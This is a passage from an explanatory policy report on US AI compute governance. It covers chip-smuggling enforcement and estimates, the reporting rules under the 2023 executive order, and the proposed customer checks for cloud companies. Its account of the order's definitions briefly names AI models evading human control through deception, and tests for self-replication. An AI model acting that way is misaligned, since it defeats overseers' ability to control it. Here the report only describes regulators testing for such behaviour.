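### Warnings to sellers and larger fines

With so few inspectors, BIS depended on sellers to check their own customers. On May 13, 2025, it issued guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips, listing warning signs and the checks a company should make before shipping. Such guidance creates no new license requirement, but export law covers what a seller had reason to know as well as what it knew, so a company that ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance.

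Penalties from BIS's civil and criminal cases also rose, from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. The increase is measured from an unusually weak year, though the administration presents it as proof of a turnaround. In 2023 BIS had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to Huawei. One $95 million penalty, on Cadence Design Systems, made up nearly nine tenths of the civil total for 2025. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, the maximum the law allowed.

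These cases show that BIS could punish large American companies. But they concerned chip-design products and chipmaking equipment, so they provide little evidence of how well BIS policed the ban on AI chips.

### How many chips reached China

Nobody knows exactly how many banned chips are in China, because successful smuggling leaves few public records, but several groups have published estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) published its figure for 2024 in June 2025. The *Financial Times* followed in July with an estimate of recent sales, summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covered the whole period through 2025. Another Epoch AI estimate, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, is based on customs records. In September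 2026 the research group C4ADS (2026) published a count of documented shipments. In November the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published the largest figure, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug et al. 2026).

| Source | Period covered | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| *Financial Times*, via Engadget | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion | Not given |
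| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025, one trade route | About $3 billion | Not given |
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | A minimum |
| SemiAnalysis, in Patel and colleagues | Not stated | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |

The CNAS range is wide because the estimate multiplies two uncertain quantities. According to Epoch AI, the model assumes that about 38 to 150 sellers were active in China and that each moved 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The product ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips a year to 1.8 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the model through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents.

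Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China. Epoch reduced this number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then increased it to account for smuggling that nobody noticed, which gave about 530,000. The second estimates sales inside China, much as CNAS did, and gives about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, although both estimates may count some of the same chips.

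The first calculation depends most on the assumption that the public learns of roughly a quarter of diverted chips. Epoch AI chose this rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Two alleged cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and neither has yet been proven in court. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

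SemiAnalysis measures diverted chips by the electricity they need. At the rate given earlier for a large cluster, about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, its figure of 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* put the number at up to 1.5 million. Newer chips draw more power but also compute much faster, so the same electricity could represent fewer chips and more computing power. Either way, SemiAnalysis's figure is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, and it may include chips that arrived in 2026. It comes from a private model of where AI chips go after production, and SemiAnalysis has not published enough of the model for outsiders to check it.

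*No Red Flags*, a later article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), supported the figure with trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they went next. The customs category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. On this basis, Nanos and colleagues estimated that suspicious trade was at least about $11 billion in 2026. Juniewicz used a similar mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records and obtained a much smaller total for the previous two years.

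It therefore seems likely that hundreds of thousands of chips were diverted, but a more exact figure would be false precision. In Epoch AI's central estimate, the diverted chips provide only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a larger Chinese total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, because it includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The diverted chips are a little under a quarter of that total.

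### Three cases

Between President Trump's return to office and November 2026, the Justice Department charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement with the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026).

The largest prosecution concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder who sat on the company's board, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is almost 29 times the 2025 budget of BIS's enforcement unit. Prosecutors believe most of the servers went to China, but Epoch AI points out that they traced $510 million worth there in the indictment. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

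In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The scheme involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China, and this figure is among the firmest on its list because it is based on the plea agreement.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most disputed case. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that it also sent some chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the government's request, it found about 86,000 chips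 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them in additional warehouses but did not publish a count.

The official investigation of Megaspeed moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no report of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, and the joint statement six days later announced none.

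By then the case had become a political scandal because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. House Democrats demanded records on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and why the inquiry changed hands (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

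Other governments have also started to police the trade. Under US pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In November 2026, the BIS rule that restricted remote access also extended license requirements to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the "unacceptable risk of diversion".

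### Location checks and whistleblower rewards

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying where exported chips are, so that officials would not have to visit every buyer. The department could choose among inspections, statements from the owner and signals from the chip itself.

For the last option, a server in a known place could send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because ordinary network delays could have caused it.

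The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster described the conversations to *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not put this in writing or confirm it publicly. But on November 30, 2026, it announced that specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its processor-tracking software, which would support government audits.

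The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and calls for verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objected that a year is too long and that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the second objection matters in practice because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

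Senate Banking chair Tim Scott approved adding the location verification bill to the annual defense bill on December 3, 2026, along with one bill on chip sales and another on chipmaking equipment. Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Location verification was then close to becoming law, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. By the sorting test, it is mainly a visibility measure, since it would tell the government where chips are, though not what anyone trains on them.

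Whistleblower rewards have made less progress. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from April 2025, would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. Rewards could help find smuggling efficiently, because employees and brokers know things an inspector would need months to discover. The bill is not among the three that Scott cleared for the defense package.

### A ban on paper or a costly obstacle

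Critics can reasonably say that the chip ban went largely unenforced for several years. BIS had about a dozen officers abroad and lost track of inspections it had ordered, and its first very large chip-smuggling case came more than three years after the ban. CNAS concluded that the likely scale of smuggling "significantly undermines" American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled computing power is comparable to all the computing power that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Smuggling on that scale could defeat the ban if its aim was to prevent any Chinese company from training the most capable models.

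Defenders of the ban point to China's total computing power. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, considers the controls broadly effective because China is projected to own less than 5 percent as much computing power as America in 2026. Domestic production cannot close the gap soon. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output in 2026 will be under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Chris McGuire's forecast is close to that. Epoch AI also suggests that smuggled chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a given budget buys only half to two thirds as many.

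The second view is more convincing about China's overall computing power, although heavy American spending explains part of the gap and King's figure leaves out rented chips. Smuggling still made a large difference to China. If a third of its computing power was smuggled, smuggling raised the total by half. The higher price of chips in China also depends partly on policing, because sellers charge for the risk they take. Weak policing lowers that price, which also weakens the case for the ban as a costly obstacle.

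## Reporting duties under the 2023 US executive order

The chip controls gave BIS little information about the models that American companies were training in the United States. President Biden tried to close that gap with Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the most powerful AI models and the owners of the largest computing clusters. BIS took on the work, surveying companies once in January 2024 and proposing permanent quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized the proposal.

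### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The developers' duty applied to any company building, or showing an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to keep users from these abilities.

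Such a company had to describe its current and planned training, state who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the final values of its parameters), and explain how it protected the weights and the training process from theft and sabotage. The government had an interest in how well companies guarded the weights because anyone who copies them has the model.

The company also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance for these tests, and until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. But section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had never checked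 whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report.

Cluster owners had less to report. Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to disclose its existence, location and computing power. This covered cloud companies that trained no large models themselves. Another part of section 4.2 called for reports on foreign customers' training runs. None of these duties gave officials the power to stop a training run or close a cluster, so the duties served visibility.

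### The thresholds in chips and days

The order required the Commerce Department to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, and it set interim thresholds. A model met the threshold if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster met it if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI.

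An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision without sparsity, so a cluster needed about 101,000 of them to reach the order's cluster threshold. At the rate given earlier, they would draw more than 125 megawatts. However, the order did not name a precision. At 8 bits the H100 is twice as fast, and about 50,500 chips would be enough. Including the sparsity shortcut as well lowers the number to about 25,300. Two companies applying the same threshold could therefore arrive at cluster sizes that differed by a factor of four. TPP, the measure in the export rules, avoids this ambiguity.

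The time a training run needs to reach the reporting threshold is

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed of each chip × utilization),

where utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For 20,000 H100s working at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, the calculation is 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (20,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4), or about 12.6 million seconds, which is 146 days. (The 29 days given earlier for the same chips assumed their peak speed at 8 bits.)

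Those 20,000 chips have only a fifth of the capacity that made a cluster reportable, so a developer could train a reportable model in under five months on a cluster that nobody had to report. The developer would still have to report the model, but the government would have no separate report from the cluster's owner to check it against. A cluster could also be reportable without training any reportable model, if a cloud company divided 100,000 H100s among dozens of customers and none of them came near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A single developer using the whole cluster would pass that number in 29 days at the same utilization.

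The biological threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, was a thousand times lower than the general one and applied to much smaller organizations. A hundred H100s at 40 percent utilization perform that many operations in about 29 days, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president support industries on which the national defense depends. Section 705 authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what American industry can do. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which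 passed it to BIS.

Surveys of this kind were routine. BIS had used one to assess the AI industry in 1994, as Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI.

Major AI developers and compute providers sent initial responses to the 2024 survey, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS later called it a "pilot survey" in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

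Complaints about the survey suggest that BIS asked about safety decisions as well as hardware. The trade group SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, asked BIS to revise the questions about benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities, because the science behind both was changing quickly. It also wanted less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development, and pointed out that outside evaluators are seldom in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release.

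BIS's public documents from September 2024 name no survey respondents and report no findings. Section 705 forbids the government to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Eight months after sending the survey, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. A range that wide suggests either that BIS was still unsure after the survey or that it did not want to reveal what companies had told it in confidence. BIS cited a public analysis by Epoch AI for its statement that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

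It is unclear what happened to the data after the order was revoked. BIS may well still hold it. If so, BIS would have to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not change.

### The proposed quarterly reports

The survey collected information only once, whereas the order had called for it "on an ongoing basis". The Federal Register (2024) published BIS's proposal for regular reports on September 11, 2024. The proposal would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

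By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 each year, a company would have had to email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the six months after each date. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and 7 days to answer any follow-up. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters in a row.

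BIS had to ask about the subjects in the order but could also ask about others. Its proposal added a fourth subject, "other information" on the safety and reliability of models or on risks to national security. BIS presented this as required by the order, although section 4.2(a) does not include it. Bullock thought the proposal would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible" powers to gather information.

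BIS also changed some of the thresholds.

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Biological sequence models | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | More than 10<sup>20</sup>, without sparsity |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
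| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

The faster network requirement would have excluded some older clusters. Dropping the single-site condition would have covered more clusters, since a company could no longer stay below the threshold by splitting its machines between two buildings with a fast connection between them. Excluding sparsity removed one ambiguity in the cluster threshold, but the proposal still did not specify a precision, so the threshold could be either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s.

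Less visibly, the proposal also changed which operations counted, from all those used to train a model under the order to those in a "training run". Two runs of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each on the same model would together exceed the order's threshold but arguably not the proposal's. BIS defined training broadly enough to include later fine-tuning, so it might have treated the two as one run.

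The six-month look-ahead mattered because a company could otherwise complete a whole training run between quarterly notices. If a company decided on April 16 to start training immediately on 20,000 H100s, its next notice would be due on July 15, the 90th day of a 146-day run. If BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would arrive by August 14, less than four weeks before the run ended. With 100,000 H100s, the run would end by mid-May, two months before the notice was due. Companies seldom start runs this large as soon as they decide on them, though, and a run planned six months ahead would appear in one or two notices before it began.

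BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours a quarter. SIIA called the estimate too low, and so did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), because a large company's engineers, testers, lawyers and business planners would all have to contribute. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and SIIA wanted them once or twice a year. Yet even if BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees. Companies that can pay for 10<sup>26</sup> operations can afford those salaries, although the short deadlines might have taken senior specialists away from other work.

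### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Opponents argued that an emergency law for arms production did not entitle BIS to collect reports on AI. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the proposal an abuse of the Defense Production Act, arguing that AI was not an emergency and that the reports would continue indefinitely. Bullock quotes a similar complaint from President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". The proposal was also unusual because the government had mainly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry.

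Bullock replied that nothing in the act limits such surveys to a single occasion. The act defines "national defense" to include homeland security, critical infrastructure, energy and space, and presidents of both parties have used it for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. The former federal judge Jamie Baker predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would be controversial, but considered the authority it gives "strong".

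BIS based its own case on military suppliers. It argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI models, so the government needed to know which companies were developing such models, how reliable the models were and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS said the government also needed to prepare for adversaries who would use similar models. This reasoning fits the statute well, if somewhat too neatly. The order's questions about self-replication and biological weapons came from a wider concern about the dangers of AI, but BIS had to present them as questions about the defense industry because the law available to it concerned that industry.

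BIS and Bullock have the better legal argument because the text of section 705 is very broad. No court had to decide the question. The companies most likely to sue were those that would have to report, and according to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked to report twice a year and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to restrict its use of that information.

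Companies had some reason to care about that last point. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*, a note on the proposal by the law firm Winston & Strawn, observed that the reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to keep from China through export controls. The agency reading the reports would also have written those controls.

### Whether BIS could keep the information safe

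The reports would have given one agency every leading developer's training plans and a description of how each protected its weights. A foreign intelligence service would find this collection very useful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation warned that the proposal put proprietary information at risk, and the Chamber asked BIS to exempt the reports from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records.

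Companies had good protection against deliberate disclosure. BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential, and section 705 restricts publication whether or not someone files a request. The objection that hackers could steal the information was stronger, because a legal ban on disclosure does not stop them. SIIA said email was a poor way to send sensitive information about AI models. It warned that encrypting an attachment offers little protection if the password is sent in a second message and someone gains access to the recipient's inbox. It recommended an isolated system with strict access controls, possibly modeled on a web portal that the government's cybersecurity agency already used.

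The proposal required email only for the first notice. BIS would later have prescribed how to submit the detailed answers, and it asked for comments on how to collect and store them. BIS could therefore have addressed SIIA's criticism in a final rule. But even the first notice would have been sensitive, because it would have revealed that a company intended to train a very large model within six months.

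### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A large training run does not necessarily produce a dangerous model. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) pointed to improving algorithms, as Sastry and colleagues had. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold misses more models of concern, because a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations may eventually do what once took 10<sup>26</sup>.

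The order contained two partial remedies: it set the much lower threshold for biological models, where a small model might do great harm, and it told Commerce to update all the thresholds regularly. BIS weakened the first remedy by leaving biological models for a separate survey. BIS expected that updates might limit how many companies had to report as AI developed, which implies higher thresholds, whereas Chaudhry's point about algorithms would be a reason to lower them.

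BIS had reason to consider raising the reporting thresholds, because fixed thresholds would soon have covered many companies well behind the leaders. In 2024 hardly any model exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but computing power was growing fast. The thirteen large US data centers that Epoch AI tracked in 2026 hold an average of about 190,000 H100-equivalents each, nearly twice the 16-bit cluster threshold.

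The best argument for using compute is that a company can calculate it before training starts, by multiplying its number of chips by their speed and the planned length of the run. It can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. A company and a regulator could calculate hardly any other trigger for a notice six months ahead. Crossing the threshold also had modest consequences. BIS would ask questions, and the answers would include test results, which bear on danger more directly than compute does. A false alarm would have taken some staff time, but a model below the threshold would have gone unreported altogether.

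Companies would still have had to count operations the same way. SIIA noted that several counting methods existed and asked BIS to adopt the principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had agreed on after the January survey.

Chaudhry was more concerned that BIS would have to take companies at their word. Chaudhry's comment proposed a registry of large collections of chips in the United States, with separate reports from chipmakers and data centers that officials could compare with those of developers. Chaudhry also asked for a confidential channel for employees, the raw data from red-team tests, and notice within a week whenever a model showed an unexpected dangerous ability. The suggested threshold for the registry was the order's 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, so it would have helped with the 20,000-chip case only if it also covered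 smaller clusters. Section 705 already allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises, but BIS's proposal did not set up an inspection program.

### The revocation and what followed

Bullock wrote in October 2024 that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he ordered officials to review agencies' actions under the order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy.

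BIS took more than ten months after the order to propose a reporting rule, and the comment period ended on October 11, 2024, which left only 101 days to finalize it before the change of president. BIS had put its chip controls into force without waiting for comments, but it sought comments on the reporting rule first. Even a final rule might not have lasted, since BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion framework, which was already a rule.

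The revocation did not formally withdraw the proposal. The tracker AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from November 2024. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's regulatory agenda still listed it at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that BIS meant to finish it, because an agency can leave an old entry on its agenda without consequence, and the target dates for several other rules on the list had already passed.

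*Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the department's 2026 agenda, does not list the proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so it might omit a domestic reporting rule for that reason alone. The proposal is most likely dormant. The order that called for it is no longer in force, but BIS still has its authority under the Defense Production Act and could survey companies again without a new law.

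On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An earlier outline had suggested 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text explicitly rules out licensing or advance approval.

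Access to a finished model lets officials run their own tests, which the 2023 order did not provide for. But this access comes at the end of development, and a company can decline to give it. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have learned of a large training run up to six months before it began, and companies that failed to report one would have faced civil or criminal penalties.

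## Customer checks for cloud companies and the licensing of remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could usually rent one. American export law applied to shipping a chip, but BIS had concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law-firm note. BIS also did not count running a program on an American server for foreign users as an export, provided that those users could not download the program or receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

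BIS took this position years before developers began training large language models on rented chips. The chip bans later gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips they could no longer buy. Alibaba, for example, rented chips from Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling.

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that train large AI models. In November 2026 it began requiring licenses for chips in data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

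### An order against hackers

The customer checks were originally aimed at hackers, not AI. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning cloud computing in which the customer rents servers, storage and networks. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and spy, then quickly switching to others, according to the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Some bought access through foreign resellers who might not record their customers' identities, so investigators who demanded those records might get none.

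The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and allowing restrictions on accounts used for attacks. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. It published the proposed rule on January 29, 2024, three years after the order. By then, President Biden's 2023 order had also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models and to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers. BIS covered both orders in one proposal.

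### Identifying customers and their owners

The proposal covered far more than AI chips. It defined IaaS as any service, including a free trial, that let customers run software they chose on someone else's computers. The definition therefore covered both a student trying out a free server and a company renting thousands of processors. It also included content delivery networks and proxy services, but not domain name registration.

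Every American cloud company would have needed a customer identification program, a written procedure for verifying who its customers are. It would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would have needed these details from everyone to tell who was foreign, but it would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign owners.

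BIS let companies choose how to verify customers, with or without documents, as long as the method supported a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. The procedure also had to say when the company would refuse an account, when it would allow temporary access under closer monitoring, and how a legitimate customer who failed the check could correct the problem.

For corporate customers, the checks extended to "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25 percent of it. A front company with five equal owners, each holding 20 percent, would have had no beneficial owner under the ownership test. The cloud company would then have had to work out who exercised "substantial control", a phrase that BIS asked the public to help define.

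American resellers counted as cloud companies and could adopt the program of the company whose servers they sold. BIS could not as easily supervise foreign resellers, so it would have required their American suppliers to make them run programs too. But BIS excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, after commenters argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order. A subsidiary in Singapore that rented out its own servers could therefore have signed up Chinese customers without these checks.

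Most of the information would have stayed with the companies. They would have reported on their programs to the Commerce Department and made written descriptions of them available for inspection, but investigators would have had to request a particular customer's records. This is still a visibility measure because it was meant to ensure that those records existed when investigators asked for them.

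### Reports on foreign training runs

A cloud company would have had to report to the government, without being asked, when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have had to identify the person and disclose the training run. A foreign reseller would have reported to its American supplier, which would have passed the report on. The supplier would have had to stop serving any reseller that refused to report.

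BIS listed the abilities that concerned it, including finding software vulnerabilities, manipulating people, generating disinformation and remotely controlling a cyberattack. It put off setting the technical conditions, which it said might include a compute threshold. The 2023 order had set an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for these reports.

"Knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable. BIS could also infer it when a company deliberately avoided the facts, so a cloud company could not protect itself by declining to ask what a customer was doing.

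A compute threshold suits cloud companies because they already know how many chips a customer rents and for how long. From this they can calculate the most operations the customer could have performed, without looking at the customer's data. In the earlier example, 20,000 H100s needed 146 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 each. A company will normally know a good deal about a customer who spends that much.

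However, a developer could divide the work over time by renting the chips from one company for 73 days, saving the half-trained model and finishing it with another company's chips. Each company would see only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, half the threshold, and might have no reason to suspect the rest.

### The power to cut off customers and countries

The proposal also set out how the Commerce Secretary would use two "special measures" from the 2021 order. The first would let the Secretary prohibit or set conditions on cloud accounts for a foreign person or company with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of selling them for that purpose. The second would let the Secretary restrict accounts for foreign persons in a country where a significant number of people used or sold American cloud services in this way.

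Both measures required an investigation and consultation with other agencies. They belong under enforcement, and the measure against individuals fits there better than the chip bans do, because a customer would lose access to computing power for something it had done. The measure against countries was much blunter, since it could have cut off a hospital or a shop because other people in the same country were hackers.

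### Objections from the cloud industry and the replies

The comments that BIS summarized in its proposal date from 2021, so they concern identity checks and special measures but not the AI reports. Respondents disagreed about how much the rule should cover. Many wanted a broad definition of cloud services that would catch as much malicious activity as possible. Others wanted to exclude companies that sell finished software or development platforms. Some opposed any exemptions, while others wanted to spare cloud companies with good security practices the cost of the checks. BIS chose a broad definition of infrastructure but let companies apply for exemptions.

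Most respondents expected the checks to be a burden and worried that they would be costly. They said that cloud companies had no common practice but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. BIS answered that many companies already collected the data it wanted. It also dropped a plan to verify national identification numbers, and it would have given companies about a year to comply. The reply is only partly convincing, because verifying the owners of a foreign business takes much more than an email address and a payment method.

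On privacy, some respondents wanted assurance that companies could follow the rule without breaking European or Californian data protection law. Others complained that European law had already made it harder for American police to get records from companies that register domain names, and wanted the rule to make this easier. BIS said the data it required was either not legally protected or covered by exemptions.

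Skeptics also predicted that skilled hackers would evade identity checks and that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. These objections are strong for ordinary servers, because a hacker needs only a small server and a stolen identity, and companies in many countries rent out such servers. The objections are weaker for AI training, which requires thousands of scarce chips and a lot of money. A proposal limited to large AI clusters would have avoided much of the cost and most of the evasion, although it would have done little about the hackers whom the 2021 order targeted.

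### Whether the proposal is still pending

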